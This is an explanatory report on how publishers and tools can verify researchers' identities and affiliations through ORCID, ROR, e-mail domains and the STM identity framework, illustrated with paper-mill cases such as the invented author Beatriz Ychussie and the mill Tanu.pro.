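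A tool can look up a paper's DOI and find out in one step whether it has been retracted, but checking an author is harder. No database lists fake researchers, and a database of real ones would be incomplete, so a missing name would prove little. Researchers may also share a name or publish under several. The tool therefore has to gather evidence from several places and decide how much weight to give each piece.

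## What does an ORCID iD prove about a person?

A working ORCID iD proves that somebody registered an account with ORCID. If the author signed in to ORCID when submitting a paper, the iD also proves that the author controls that account. It doesn't prove that the holder is a researcher or that they use their real name. Any evidence of either has to come from the other entries in the ORCID record, and its value depends on who added them.

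### Registration and the check digit

Registering for an ORCID iD is free. Baglioni, Manghi and colleagues (2021) report in *We Can Make a Better Use of ORCID* that registration required only a first name and a valid e-mail address, while a surname and an affiliation were optional. New users must confirm their e-mail address before they can add most entries by hand, but they can change the name on the account and connect it to other systems, such as a journal's, without confirming the address.

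ORCID assigns the numbers at random, so an iD contains no information about its holder's country, institution or field. Only the last character has a meaning. It is a check digit, which ORCID calculates from the other 15 to catch typing errors. Take 0000-0002-1825-0097. Starting from zero, we add each of the first 15 digits in turn and double the running total each time:

| Digit | Seven zeros | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
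| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total after adding and doubling | 0 | 4 | 10 | 36 | 76 | 162 | 324 | 648 | 1,314 |

Dividing 1,314 by 11 leaves a remainder of 5, and subtracting 5 from 12 gives the final digit, 7. (A result of 10 is written as X, 11 as 0 and 12 as 1.) If somebody typed 1852 instead of 1825, the final digit would have to be 3, not 7, so a submission form could catch the mistake.

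This iD is valid, but it belongs to Josiah Carberry, a fictional professor whom ORCID uses as an example. A number can also have the right check digit without belonging to anybody. For example, Baglioni and colleagues found an article with the iD 0000-0001-2345-6754, which led to no record at the time. A tool should therefore check the digit and look up the record.

### Who can write to a record

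Entries in an ORCID record come either from its holder or from ORCID member organisations that have the holder's permission to add them. Members sign an agreement to add accurate data, and they can change or delete only the entries they added.

An entry that the holder typed in is self-asserted, so nobody else has confirmed it. An entry that a member organisation added or validated is a trust marker, and ORCID displays it with a green check mark and the name of its source. There are several kinds:

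| Trust marker | Who adds it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment or education | A university or other institution | The institution links this account to a post or a course of study | Whether the holder did the research in a given paper |
| Funding award | A funder | The funder links this account to a grant | Whether a given paper came from that grant |
| Published work | A publisher, Crossref or DataCite | The work's metadata include this iD | Whether the holder wrote the work, and whether it is sound |
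| Peer review | A publisher | The publisher credits this account with a review | Whether the reviewer was who they claimed to be |
| Editorial service | A journal or publisher | The organisation credits this account with an editorial role | Whether the editor acted honestly |
| Verified e-mail domain | ORCID | The holder received mail at an address in this domain | What connection the holder has to the institution |

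Whether a published work has a check mark on an ORCID record can depend on how it was added. According to DataCite's *Why don't my works have a trust marker in ORCID*, researchers can turn on automatic updates, and DataCite then adds any work whose metadata lists their iD as a creator's, with a check mark. If a researcher adds the same work through DataCite's search page, it gets no check mark because ORCID counts the researcher as the source. Nobody checks who wrote the work in either case.

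Trust markers can still save a lot of time. In a webinar, ORCID (2022) described PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data that received more than 50 access applications a day and had few good ways to tell which applicants were real. An ORCID record showed PhysioNet's reviewers an applicant's employment, publications and awards in one place.

ORCID also relies on its users to report false entries. *How PIDs Demonstrate Identity*, a June 2024 presentation by ORCID staff members Shillum, Petro and Demeranville, explains that anybody can dispute the data in a record. ORCID takes disputed records out of use until the holder corrects or withdraws the data. It also uses machine learning to find obvious spam.

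### Signed in or typed in

An iD is authenticated if a system collected it by having the holder sign in. On a journal's website, for example, the author clicks an ORCID button and signs in on ORCID's own site, and ORCID passes the iD back to the journal. ORCID's *Integration and API FAQ* requires organisations to collect iDs this way.

Many systems have let people type an iD instead. Baglioni and colleagues named Zenodo and Figshare, another large repository, as examples in 2021. Anyone can copy a real professor's iD from their public record and enter it in these systems. The iD will pass the check digit test and lead to a genuine record, so a paper with a stolen name can also have the matching iD.

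Crossref's metadata have a field that was meant to separate the two cases, but it is almost useless in practice. When a publisher deposits an author's iD, it can mark whether the iD is authenticated with the value "true" or "false". In *Authenticated-orcid*, a thread on Crossref's forum, Nick asked about a colleague's article that had the value "false". A Crossref employee replied that the publisher sets the value, that it defaults to "false" when the publisher supplies nothing, and that most iDs have this default. The employee advised ignoring the field.

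So an iD marked "false" may have been authenticated rather than typed in. Finez, in *[OJS 3.4.0.5] Authenticated ORCID iDs not appearing in Crossref metadata*, describes a journal where about 30% of the authors had authenticated their iDs through the journal's software, yet Crossref showed 0% as authenticated. A "true" is better evidence, but it is only a claim by the publisher. ORCID's *Other methods for getting authenticated iDs* warns that ORCID cannot guarantee that anyone authenticated the iDs in DOI metadata. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) maintains a format for journal articles with the same label, and the sample entry in NLM's *authenticated* marks the iD of Josiah Carberry, an invented author, as "true". The entry is only an illustration, but a real journal could correctly do the same if the person using an invented name had signed in to ORCID.

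A tool can learn more by checking whether the paper appears in the ORCID record. Crossref e-mails the record's holder for permission before it first adds a work. If the paper is listed with Crossref as its source, the holder has at some point let Crossref add works, which a stranger who copied the iD could not have done for them. But this doesn't show that the holder approved this particular paper. Under DataCite's automatic update, for example, a fake paper with a real researcher's iD would go straight into that researcher's record, with a green check mark, and stay there until the researcher noticed and deleted it.

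A missing entry proves little, since many authors never respond to the permission request. Indexes may also fail to use an iD that the publisher supplied. OpenAlex had assigned the article by Nick's colleague to another author with the same surname and initial, although the publisher had evidently supplied the colleague's iD.

### Verified e-mail domains

Universities that belong to ORCID can add employment entries by connecting their own systems to it or using its Affiliation Manager tool, but many do neither. In September 2024 ORCID introduced a trust marker that doesn't depend on the university. When a holder confirms an e-mail address, ORCID compares the part after the "@" with a list of institutional domains based on ROR data. If the domain is on the list, the holder can display the domain with a green check mark.

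Displaying only the domain protects the holder's privacy. ORCID said at the launch that fewer than 5% of its users make their e-mail addresses public, because of spam and privacy concerns. Some publishers insisted on institutional addresses for correspondence, and ORCID hoped they would accept the verified domain instead, so that authors could use a personal address they would keep after leaving their current job.

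At the launch, about 2.9 million active records had a verified institutional domain, but most of these domains were hidden from the public. ORCID gave each existing domain the same privacy setting as its e-mail address, usually "Only me". Domains that users verify now are normally public. According to its *Registry release notes*, ORCID prompted holders to make their domains public in November and December 2024, and again in March 2025. The notes run to July 2026 but don't include a new total that would show how many people agreed.

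ORCID reasons that anybody with a verified institutional email address has an association with the institution. This is probably true in most cases, but the association may be slight. Of the 94 fake reviewer profiles on OpenReview, 92 had a confirmed email address at a reputable university. People also leave institutions, so the marker is evidence of an association only on the date ORCID verified the domain. Since November 2024, ORCID has shown that date if it has one.

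### Misused iDs

Baglioni and colleagues studied misused iDs through OpenAIRE, a European service that combines records from more than 96,000 sources, including ORCID, Crossref and DataCite. They described five problems and estimated how common four of them were. About 0.1% of the ORCID records with at least one listed work belonged to people who had registered more than once. A handful belonged to a journal or an institute instead of a person. About 0.3% of the iDs in papers' metadata did not exist. For 0.5% of the records with listed works, somebody had attached the iD to the wrong author at least once, sometimes to a co-author on the same paper.

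These figures are five years old, and they are minimums because the researchers found most of the problems by comparing names. Most of the errors they describe look like carelessness, such as some universities creating iDs for new employees who already have one. Wrongly attached iDs were evidently still a problem in August 2025, when ORCID changed how it displays contributors' names, partly because an incorrect iD could make the wrong name appear.

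The fifth problem was fake records, which they could not count. Most of those they saw were spam, such as profiles advertising escort services, whose creators wanted links from ORCID to raise their sites in search results. (This doesn't work, because ORCID tells search engines to ignore the links.) Spam records are easy to recognise because they have no academic content. But an invented mathematician with four real papers would have counted as an ordinary user in this study. The low error rates therefore suggest that ORCID's data is generally reliable, but they don't show how many paper-mill personas have iDs.

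ORCID has since improved its spam detection, most recently in March 2025, according to its release notes. The notes don't include the number of records it removed.

### Why ORCID doesn't check identities itself

Shillum and colleagues argue against requiring every ORCID user to show a passport, because a passport confirms a person's legal name and date of birth, neither of which shows whether they are a researcher. Collecting this information would also intrude on people's privacy, and ORCID would struggle to apply the same standard in every country.

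Their alternative is to have many organisations each confirm what they already know. A university knows whom it employs, a funder knows who received its grants, and a publisher knows which account submitted a paper. Researchers usually make this information public anyway. The evidence builds up over a career, and a forger would have to deceive several organisations to fake a complete record.

Baglioni and colleagues point out that stricter registration would cost more and could exclude early-career and independent researchers, who may have little to show at first. Because they found low rates of misuse, they judged ORCID's choice of open registration successful overall, but they suggested that users might now accept more mandatory fields, such as a surname and an affiliation.

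STM, the publishers' association, prioritises a verified identity over a track record, so that a journal can hold somebody to account. Its disagreement with ORCID matters most for invented people such as Beatriz Ychussie. A passport check would stop her at once, while ORCID's approach would work only if the organisations adding to her record noticed that something was wrong.

### Uneven coverage

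ORCID's approach works only if organisations vouch for people, and most universities rarely do. SCImago Lab's *Institution-Asserted ORCID Affiliations as Indicators of Research Performance and Institutional Standing* (2026) analysed ORCID's public data for 2024 and found 12.9 million affiliations across the 8.9 million records that had at least one. Institutions had added 316,085 of these affiliations, or about 2.5%, and nearly all the others were self-asserted.

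The share varies widely by region. These figures cover the 9.2 million affiliations that SCImago could match to an institution in its rankings:

| Region | Affiliations | Added by the institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pacific | 226,888 | 11.9% |
| Western Europe | 2,494,544 | 7.9% |
| Eastern Europe | 522,227 | 2.4% |
| Northern America | 1,637,622 | 2.0% |
| Middle East | 614,298 | 1.5% |
| Africa | 258,570 | 1.5% |
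| Asia | 2,078,137 | 0.8% |
| Latin America | 1,217,878 | 0.7% |

Western Europe has 27% of these affiliations but 64% of the confirmed ones. More prestigious institutions also confirm more of their affiliations, with an average of 1.71% in the top quarter of SCImago's ranking and 0.24% in the bottom quarter. Hospitals and companies confirm less than 1% of theirs. A tool that trusted authors less for lacking a confirmed affiliation would mostly be penalising them for where they work, as the language models did when they gave higher scores to papers from Harvard.

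Part of the reason is that few institutions in some regions belong to ORCID. In December 2025, ORCID had 1,518 member organisations in 70 countries, including 676 in Europe but only 136 in Latin America and 136 in the Middle East and Africa. ORCID gained 125 members in 2025 and launched two new consortia in Africa.

But more members would not be enough, because many universities evidently belong to ORCID without adding much to it. In mid-2024 Shillum and colleagues could match 2.25 million active records to member organisations by e-mail address, about seven times the number of affiliations that institutions had confirmed. In its plan for 2026 to 2029, ORCID aims to increase the proportion of members that contribute data as well as use it. Since March 2026, members have also been able to have ORCID prompt researchers who have not yet connected their records to their university's system.

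Shillum and colleagues report more encouragingly that 44% of active records had at least one trust marker in 2024, even before e-mail domains counted as trust markers. The figures differ because most trust markers are not affiliations. The 20 largest integrations alone had added 46 million trust markers, and publishers have added the most. A typical record with a trust marker therefore has a confirmed publication rather than a confirmed employer.

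### Real papers by invented people

Publications are the easiest marker for a paper mill to supply. Suppose a mill registers an iD for an invented mathematician, using a new Gmail address, and signs in with it when submitting a manuscript. The journal accepts the paper and sends the iD to Crossref with the rest of the metadata. Crossref asks for permission to update the ORCID record, the mill grants it, and the publication appears on the record with a green check mark. If a journal then invites the mathematician to review a paper and credits the review through ORCID, the record gains a second kind of marker.

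The organisations' trust markers are accurate, since the paper exists and this account did submit it. But they confirm only the persona's activity, not that a real person is behind it. The mill behind Ychussie got 13 personas published, and each could have built up such a record. When someone buys authorship, their record also gains a genuine trust marker for a paper they had no part in.

Someone running a fake persona may not even need a journal to have a work added automatically to its ORCID record. If a repository registers its DOIs with DataCite and lets uploaders type in an iD, somebody could upload a worthless paper, enter the persona's iD and wait for the automatic update to add it. The entry has the same green check mark as an article in a leading journal, and a reader can tell the two apart only by checking the entry's source and the work itself.

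ORCID argues that every verified publication makes a researcher's profile more trustworthy. This is reasonable for the average record, because most people with several journal articles are real researchers. The argument is weaker for a suspicious record, because a paper mill can produce publications to make a profile look trustworthy. Ten papers from one mill are hardly better evidence than one, but a paper, a grant and a job confirmed by three unrelated organisations would be hard to fake.

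Even when its holder is fictional, an iD can help expose a paper mill because it links everything the account has published or reviewed. An investigator who exposes one paper can find the rest immediately. Shillum and colleagues suggest using these links to map paper mills and groups that cite one another. They quote Simon Porter and Leslie McIntosh, who study networks of sold authorship and argue that low use of ORCID makes it easier for paper mills to operate. A careful mill could avoid these links by registering a new iD for each paper, but its personas would then have no track record to show an editor.

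An employment entry added by a real university is the hardest marker for an invented person to get. Roskilde University would have had no reason to add one for Ychussie. But an editor could not have concluded much from its absence, because about 92% of affiliations in Western Europe also lack this confirmation.

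## How can a claimed affiliation be checked?

The affiliation "Mathematics Institute, Roskilde University" on a paper implies that an organisation exists, that these words refer to it, and that the author belongs to it. In Beatriz Ychussie's case, only the last was false. Asteria Horizon University does not exist. ROR, the registry of research organisations, can usually show whether an organisation exists and often helps identify which one is meant, but it holds no information about people.

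### Does the organisation exist?

ROR (2026) listed 125,065 organisations in its April release. Unlike researchers with ORCID, organisations don't register themselves or control their own records. ROR's *Requesting registry updates* explains that anyone can propose an addition or correction, even with no connection to the organisation, and that ROR's curators decide whether to accept it.

A request arrives through a web form or on GitHub, a public site for software projects, where anyone can follow its progress. ROR's *Journey of a curation request* (2025) describes automated triage, followed by human curators reviewing the details. ROR's *Curator Evaluation Workflow* tells curators to check whether the organisation is already listed (perhaps in another language), is real, and is in scope. Approved records usually appear within four to six weeks. ROR (2026) reported that curators processed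 more than 12,200 requests and added over 8,000 organisations in 2025.

ROR covers any organisation that produces, funds, publishes or otherwise takes part in research. Its curators look for multiple people naming the organisation in multiple reputable outlets. The website thoughtforge.me would struggle to meet this standard because its three scholars appear nowhere else. A paper mill might meet it over time by publishing papers under several invented names, all from the same invented institute. A ROR record is therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that an organisation exists, and ROR (2020) points out that inclusion implies nothing about reputation or ranking.

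A missing record is much weaker evidence of fraud. ROR normally leaves out university departments, internal units of companies, projects and one-person consultancies. A new institute also has to appear in published research before it qualifies, so ROR won't list it when its first papers come out. Organisations added in 2025 make up about 6% of the registry, and nearly all of them were presumably real before ROR listed them. A tool that treated a missing record as a sign of fraud would have wrongly flagged their researchers. Nearly a fifth of these organisations were in East Asia, where ROR has been trying to improve its coverage.

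Several fields in a record are useful for checking:

| Field | Example | Use | Catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Active, inactive or withdrawn | Shows whether the organisation still operates | Searches return only active records by default |
| Predecessor and successor | A former Max Planck institute, now part of another | Connects an old paper to today's organisation | The old record may be inactive and so hidden |
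| Locations | Pisa, Italy | Exposes a wrong city or country | Similar organisations can share a city |
| Domains | unipi.it | Allows comparison with an author's e-mail address | The field may be empty |
| Year established | 1343 | Exposes an affiliation older than the organisation | The field may be empty |

The status field can easily mislead a tool. If a 2015 paper lists an institute that has since merged with another, a default search finds nothing, even though the affiliation was correct at the time. ROR advises users who need older organisations to include inactive records and check those records for a successor.

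### Does the text refer to that organisation?

Authors and publishers write the same institution's name in many ways. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* counts almost 200,000 different text strings that refer to the University of British Columbia, including "University of Brtish Columbia". Software has to match each one to the right record.

ROR offers a free service that matches affiliations to its records. Its original method broke a long affiliation into pieces and searched for each one. In May 2026 the service switched its default to "single search", which looks for the most likely record in one query. ROR and Crossref developed this method together, and ROR's *Announcing a new affiliation matching strategy* (2025) says they designed it to produce fewer false matches, because nobody reviews the results when a program matches millions of affiliations.

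The service returns a list of candidates, each with a score between 0 and 1, and marks one as "chosen" if confidence in the match is high enough. ROR advises using that mark and ignoring the scores. ROR's *Affiliation parameter* shows why with an example from the older method, in which the service returned 11 candidates for "UCL School of Slavonic and East European Studies" and chose none. The top candidate, with a score of 0.7, was a British scholarly association for Slavonic studies, not University College London. The service can leave all candidates unchosen because nothing fits or because several records fit equally well.

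Precision is the share of a matcher's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct matches that it finds. In *ROR API affiliation search issue* (Tsai, 2026), a forum exchange with a software user, ROR product manager Adam Buttrick says single search has 97% precision and 73% recall on a random sample of affiliations from Crossref. If there were 100 correct matches to find, it would find 73, miss 27 and add about two wrong ones, so honest authors' affiliations will often fail to match.

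The 97% figure doesn't apply to invented institutions. An invented institution has no correct record, so any match is wrong and makes the institution look registered. John Tsai, the user in that exchange, found that the service matched the made-up name "Something Tech" to a real organisation, The Tech Interactive, with the highest possible score. Buttrick traced the error to an alias, "The Tech", which ROR then decided to remove.

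Real organisations without a ROR record have the same problem. OpenAlex reports that its software linked a small American biotechnology firm to a Russian research institute with a nearly identical acronym. Funders and universities use such data to screen researchers for connections to organisations on government watch lists, so a wrong link can delay a grant. OpenAlex examined about 2.5 million affiliation texts linked to 192 organisations on such lists and removed 6,191 wrong links, or about 0.25%. It still advises analysts to read the original text and never to treat a match as proof of a connection.

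Other matchers balance precision and recall differently. In *From raw affiliations to organization identifiers*, Kallipoliti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) compared matchers on 1,374 affiliation texts from Crossref, each labeled by at least two experts. Semantic Scholar's matcher reached 96.4% precision and 84.6% recall, while one based on OpenAlex's reached 91.4% precision and 92.9% recall. Their own matcher, AffRo, had the best balance, at 96.5% precision and 91.0% recall, but they seem to have tuned its settings on the same texts. They didn't test ROR's service.

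This benchmark also provides little evidence about fakes, because the researchers excluded any link for which the experts found no suitable record or could not decide on one. This would normally have removed invented institutions.

About three quarters of the correct links in the benchmark led to a parent organisation, usually because the unit named in the text has no record of its own. So a matcher would be right to link "Institute for Imaginary Topology, Roskilde University" to Roskilde, but the match would not show whether the institute exists.

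### An ambiguous example

Suppose a paper by "Elara Voss" gives the affiliation "Max Planck Institute, Germany". ROR's *Max Planck Society* (2018), last updated in June 2026, lists the society as active, based in Munich and founded in 1948. But none of the names in the record is "Max Planck Institute". The record links to more than 70 separate organisations whose names begin with those words, and the country rules out only a few of them.

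The matching service might narrow down the candidates by name length, which is no evidence of which institute is meant. Buttrick explains that single search skips any name at least four characters longer than the text it is trying to match. "Max Planck Institute, Germany" has 29 characters, so it skips names of 33 or more. If the service counts the text exactly as typed, it excludes "Max Planck Institute for Astronomy" (34) but keeps "Max Planck Institute for Physics" (32), even though nothing in the affiliation indicates physics. The service should not choose any institute here, and a tool that gets a specific one back should not accept it.

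Other details in the paper may help identify the institute. If the affiliation also mentions Frankfurt, at least two institutes still fit, because ROR lists both the *Max Planck Institute for Brain Research* and the *Max Planck Institute of Biophysics* there. An e-mail address at one of their website domains, brain.mpg.de or biophys.mpg.de respectively, would point to the right one. Without such a clue, the tool can only report that the text refers to an unspecified institute of the Max Planck Society.

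Genuine employees also write incomplete affiliations, so this vagueness is not suspicious in itself. Even if the text had named the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in full, ROR could not show whether an Elara Voss works there.

### How many papers have a ROR ID?

Matching would be unnecessary if publishers supplied ROR IDs with their papers, but few do. Crossref (2026) analysed the 140.9 million statements in its records up to March 2025 that link a person or a work to an organisation. Publishers and other members had supplied a ROR ID for 0.7% of them. Matching with single search could add one for another 67%, leaving about a third without one.

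Crossref's *2026 public data file now available* (2026) reports that the number of ROR IDs in its records increased by 250% in a year. If those for affiliations grew at the same rate, they would still cover only a little over 2%. Crossref plans to add automatic matches to its records, but according to its *On metadata enrichment* (2026), it was so far matching only references and funders.

Many records have no affiliation to match. Crossref's *Insights from a roundtable on author affiliation metadata* reports that only one in three journal articles from 2023 and 2024 came with affiliations. Some authors leave them out, and some publishers, including Elsevier and Springer Nature, withhold them, according to *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*. Coverage also depends on where a journal is based. *Beyond openness* (2025) found that 68% of a large sample of Chinese journal articles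 in OpenAlex had affiliation text and only 44% had a linked institution.

A missing ROR ID usually reflects what the publisher did. A ROR ID also doesn't prove that the author works at the institution. If Ychussie's papers had included Roskilde's ROR ID, it would have correctly identified a university where she did not work.

### Does the person belong there?

Evidence about the person has to come from the institution or from somebody's access to its systems. There are five common sources:

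| Source | What a positive result shows | Main weakness | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional sign-in | The university's system recognises this user | It may also admit students and visitors, and readers rarely see the result | The journal |
| Employment entry that a university added to ORCID | The university links this account to a post | Few researchers have one | Anyone, if the entry is public |
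| Staff page | Somebody with this name works there | It may be out of date or describe a namesake | Anyone |
| E-mail domain | Somebody can receive mail at the institution | Visitors and impostors can have addresses too | Anyone who has the address |
| Direct enquiry | The institution knows this person | It is slow, and the institution may refuse to answer | Mostly publishers |

The safest approach, as with fake reviewers, is to find the person's address on the staff page and then write to it to ask about the paper.

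ROR helps indirectly because its records include an institution's website and often its e-mail domains. A checker can start from those instead of the contact details in the paper, which a forger may have supplied. If the forger invented a clinic and gave it a website, the staff page and e-mail address would both look fine, and the checker could discover the problem only by starting from an independent source.

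A negative result from any of the five checks is not enough on its own to conclude that an affiliation is false. Ychussie's absence from Roskilde's staff pages in 2020 could have meant that she had left, and many universities don't list doctoral students or visiting researchers. A negative reply from the institution itself is stronger evidence, provided it checked its records for the year of the paper.

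### The Tanu.pro papers

E-mail domains are weak evidence about a single author, but they can expose a paper mill. Anna Abalkina noticed that some papers listed e-mail addresses whose domains did not match the authors' stated affiliations. She followed these domains and linked more than 1,500 papers to the paper mill Tanu.pro.

Tanu.pro created these addresses to submit its customers' papers. The customers could be real researchers at real universities, so ROR would list their institutions and a staff page might well list the researchers themselves. The mismatch between the address and the university showed that someone other than the university controlled the correspondence.

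One mismatched email domain means little, because a researcher may use Gmail, keep an address from a previous job or write from a hospital that belongs to the university. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when unrelated authors at many universities share the same obscure domain. A program could look for this pattern by matching each affiliation to its ROR record, comparing the author's email domain with the domains listed there, and counting how often each unexpected domain recurs across institutions. It should skip records with an empty domains field, such as the Max Planck Society's, because there is nothing to compare.

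Someone running a mill could avoid the problem by using Gmail, as the Ychussie mill did. The program would also need the papers themselves, since scholarly indexes generally don't include authors' e-mail addresses. As with advertisements for authorship, a link to the mill doesn't show what each author knew or paid.

### Affiliations that are real but bought

Some universities pay prominent researchers to list an affiliation with them on papers. *Science* reported in 2011 that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering highly cited scientists part-time posts at about $72,000 a year. In return, the scientists would spend a short time on campus and add the university as a second affiliation in a public list of highly cited researchers, which university rankings use.

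Such an affiliation would pass every check described so far. The university is in ROR, the text matches, and the researcher may have an e-mail address, a staff page and an ORCID entry from the university. If a publisher asks whether the researcher belongs there, the university will truthfully say yes, and it has a financial interest in doing so.

The affiliation may not be false. Crossref's account of its roundtable defines affiliations as the organisations where the research took place or with which the authors are associated, usually officially. A researcher with a contract meets the second half of this definition even without doing any of the work there. Defenders of these posts can also argue that visiting professors teach, advise and start collaborations, and that nobody objects when European universities hire part-time staff. The objection is that readers and ranking organisations take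 an affiliation as a sign that the university supported the research.

The other employer is more likely to object. *El País* reported in 2023 that the University of Córdoba in Spain had suspended a highly cited chemist without pay for 13 years. He had worked for King Saud University in Riyadh and a university in Moscow while under a full-time contract in Córdoba. Asking King Saud University would not have revealed any problem, because the dispute was about what his Spanish contract allowed.

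These cases show that the practice exists, but not how many second posts are in name only. A researcher's publication record can hint at such a post, for example when a distant university suddenly appears on every paper while the co-authors, grants and laboratory stay the same. Participants in Crossref's roundtable spoke of "octopus affiliations", in which one author claims many institutions that are difficult to verify. But honest researchers often have several affiliations. A doctor may work for both a hospital and a medical school, and directors of Max Planck institutes often hold honorary professorships at nearby universities.

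To tell whether a second affiliation reflects any work, a checker would have to find out what that institution contributed to the paper. The funding statement, ethics approval and equipment description sometimes show this. If all three name only the first university, the second may have contributed nothing but a salary. However, a theorist's paper would often look the same even if the theorist had spent a productive month at the second university.

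## How much identity checking should publishers do?

Publishers should check reviewers and guest editors more closely than authors, because reviewers and editors influence other people's papers. Publishers should also offer several ways to verify identity, because no single check works for every honest researcher. These are the main ideas of the Researcher Identity Verification Framework, which the publishers' association STM released as a draft in March 2025. No publisher seems to have reported yet whether such checks reduce fraud.

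### The STM framework

STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* describes a growing gap between the trust that editorial systems need and the proof that researchers can easily give. STM took comments on the draft until 31 May 2025. Lloyd, a member of the group behind it, wrote in April 2026 that the group was still turning it into practical recommendations. STM's *Researcher Identity* web page lists the group as active and mentions no later version of the draft.

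A journal that follows the framework first assesses how much harm someone in a given role could do. It then offers that person several ways to verify their identity, compares the result with the level of trust it requires, and decides whether to let them continue. Later, it adjusts those requirements based on what it learns about fraud.

Like STM's 2024 report, the framework treats who a user is and whether they do research as separate questions. This table simplifies what the accepted routes can show about each:

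| Route | Is this the person? | Do they do research? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-in through an institution | Strong evidence, if the institution passes on the name | Some evidence | Many institutions don't offer it |
| Institutional e-mail address | Some evidence | Some evidence | Impostors can get aliases |
| ORCID record with trust markers | Some evidence | Depends on who added the markers | Invented authors can collect publications |
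| Passport or driving licence | Strong evidence | None | It is intrusive, and services usually charge for each check |
| Call or other direct contact | Depends on the questions | Depends on the questions | It takes staff time |

A Gmail address alone is not enough to verify a researcher's identity, but researchers can still use one for correspondence. Lloyd demonstrated this with a made-up journal in *Addressing Research Integrity with Identity Verification* (2025), a panel at the Society for Scholarly Publishing's annual meeting. The user signs in with a Gmail address and picks a verification route. Lloyd estimated that signing in through a university takes less than a minute, a passport check several minutes, and an ORCID record with trust markers a few seconds. The journal then records the result and decides how often to repeat the check.

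Offering a choice of routes weakens the system, because a forger needs to pass only the easiest one. Beatriz Ychussie would probably have failed a passport check or a sign-in through Roskilde University. But after her first paper, the mill could have obtained a trust marker for a published work. In Lloyd's demonstration, the markers came from institutions that had confirmed the user's affiliation, which is much better evidence. A journal could require such markers, but few researchers have them.

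### An author, a reviewer and a guest editor

STM lets each publisher decide whether and how to use the framework, so it doesn't set a required level for each role. Here is how a publisher might apply the framework to three made-up people.

At the SSP panel, Lloyd asked whether cancer research might need stricter checks than seventeenth-century musicology. Suppose an independent scholar submits an article about seventeenth-century music from a Gmail address. If the journal considers the risk low, it could accept her ORCID record with one confirmed article from another publisher. If she has never published, an editor could call her and talk about her sources. A journal that receives a cancer trial from an unknown author might also ask the hospital to confirm that he works there.

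Co-authors are a harder problem. STM considers the corresponding author's identity more important because that person is responsible for the manuscript, and it treats co-authors as "secondary users" until they sign in themselves. A journal that checked only the corresponding author could therefore publish a paper with a stolen name among the co-authors. Teresa Fucito of AIP Publishing suggested e-mailing every listed author and watching for messages that bounce. This would catch made-up co-authors whose addresses don't work, but the submitting author may control the addresses provided, so it is safer to look up each co-author's address independently.

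The second person is a chemist whom an author has suggested as a reviewer. STM asked twelve publishers which fraudulent actions were most common and most serious, and fake reviewer suggestions topped the resulting list. The journal should therefore require proof of her identity before it sends her the manuscript, and might ask her to sign in through her university.

A university sign-in could also expose an impostor who has an e-mail alias in the researcher's name, the trick used in many of the fake OpenReview profiles. The impostor would receive a confirmation link sent to the alias, but signing in would identify the account behind it, which belongs to somebody else. The journal learns this only if the university shares the account holder's name, and STM notes that universities often withhold it for privacy reasons. Without the name, the journal knows only that somebody at the university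 has signed in, so it needs a second check.

The third person offers to edit a special issue of 20 papers. Guest editors can choose reviewers and accept papers, so this is the riskiest of the three roles. The journal could require a university sign-in and an ORCID record with several kinds of trust marker, then arrange a video call and contact his department through the university's own website. It should also check every reviewer he proposes. In the case COPE described, the three guest editors seem to have been real people, so they would probably have passed an identity check. Checking their nine fake reviewer accounts would have been more likely to stop the scheme.

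Other parts of research already match identity checks to risk. West and Lewis report in *Internet2 Helping Campuses with Identity Proofing* that the US National Institutes of Health requires stronger checks from institutions that use its controlled-access data repositories.

### Who has adopted it?

As far as the published accounts show, no publisher has announced that it follows the whole framework, but many use parts of it. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), based on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations, reports that more than 7,000 journals collect ORCID iDs. Some publishers also require institutional e-mail addresses and links to institutional profiles, and one unnamed publisher includes identity verification among its screening tools. The report nevertheless lists identity verification among technologies still in development, as does its one-page version from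 June 2026.

In *Balancing Trust and Accessibility*, Heard, a senior director at IEEE, recommends starting with pilots of identity checks for reviewers and editors, where the risk of fraud is higher. Heard also suggests keeping sign-in separate from the identity check, remembering users' earlier verification choices, and sharing services such as e-mail validation to reduce costs. The presentation does not mention any such system running at IEEE. Outside organisers often handle peer review for IEEE conferences, so they would have to run the checks or give IEEE access to their systems.

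Some submission software has assessed identities for years. Aries Systems' *Identity Confidence Check* (2019) describes a rating for authors and suggested reviewers in Editorial Manager, based on signals such as ORCID, institution, country and e-mail verification. Editors see a pass, an alert or a high alert, which they can override. More recently, GÉANT, which connects Europe's national research networks, built a prototype called Bona Fide that combines data from Crossref, ORCID and ROR. The prototype works with Open Journal Systems, free software that many small journals use.

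*Trust Through Verification* (2025), a presentation by the submission-platform company ChronosHub, calls the effect of identity checks on research integrity "still a hypothesis". The company starts with optional checks and uses progress displays and badges to encourage people to complete them. Optional checks are unlikely to annoy honest authors, but a forger will skip them unless the journal looks more closely at everyone who does.

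The effect of identity checks on fraud will be difficult to measure. If a publisher introduces checks and then finds less fraud, the forgers may have gone elsewhere or learned to hide better. Retractions often come years after publication, so they are slow to show a change. A publisher could introduce the checks at randomly chosen journals and compare those journals with the rest, but any paper mill that moved from the checked journals to the unchecked ones would make the checks look more effective than they were.

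### arXiv, AI conferences and a central registry

arXiv has become stricter about new authors. It announced in *Latest news* that it would stop accepting institutional e-mail addresses as a qualification from 21 January 2026. Jones (2026), in *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*, explains that such an address used to be enough for a first submission. Newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field, while people who have already posted in the same section don't. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam, described the change to Jones as an attempt to reduce a rising tide of fraudulent submissions.

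An endorsement shows that somebody in the field was willing to vouch for the newcomer, but it doesn't verify the newcomer's identity. The endorser may know them only from a few e-mails. Established authors could also sell endorsements, as some researchers already sell places on papers. The rule still makes mass submission harder because each new account needs a willing endorser, whom arXiv can trace if the account turns out to be fake.

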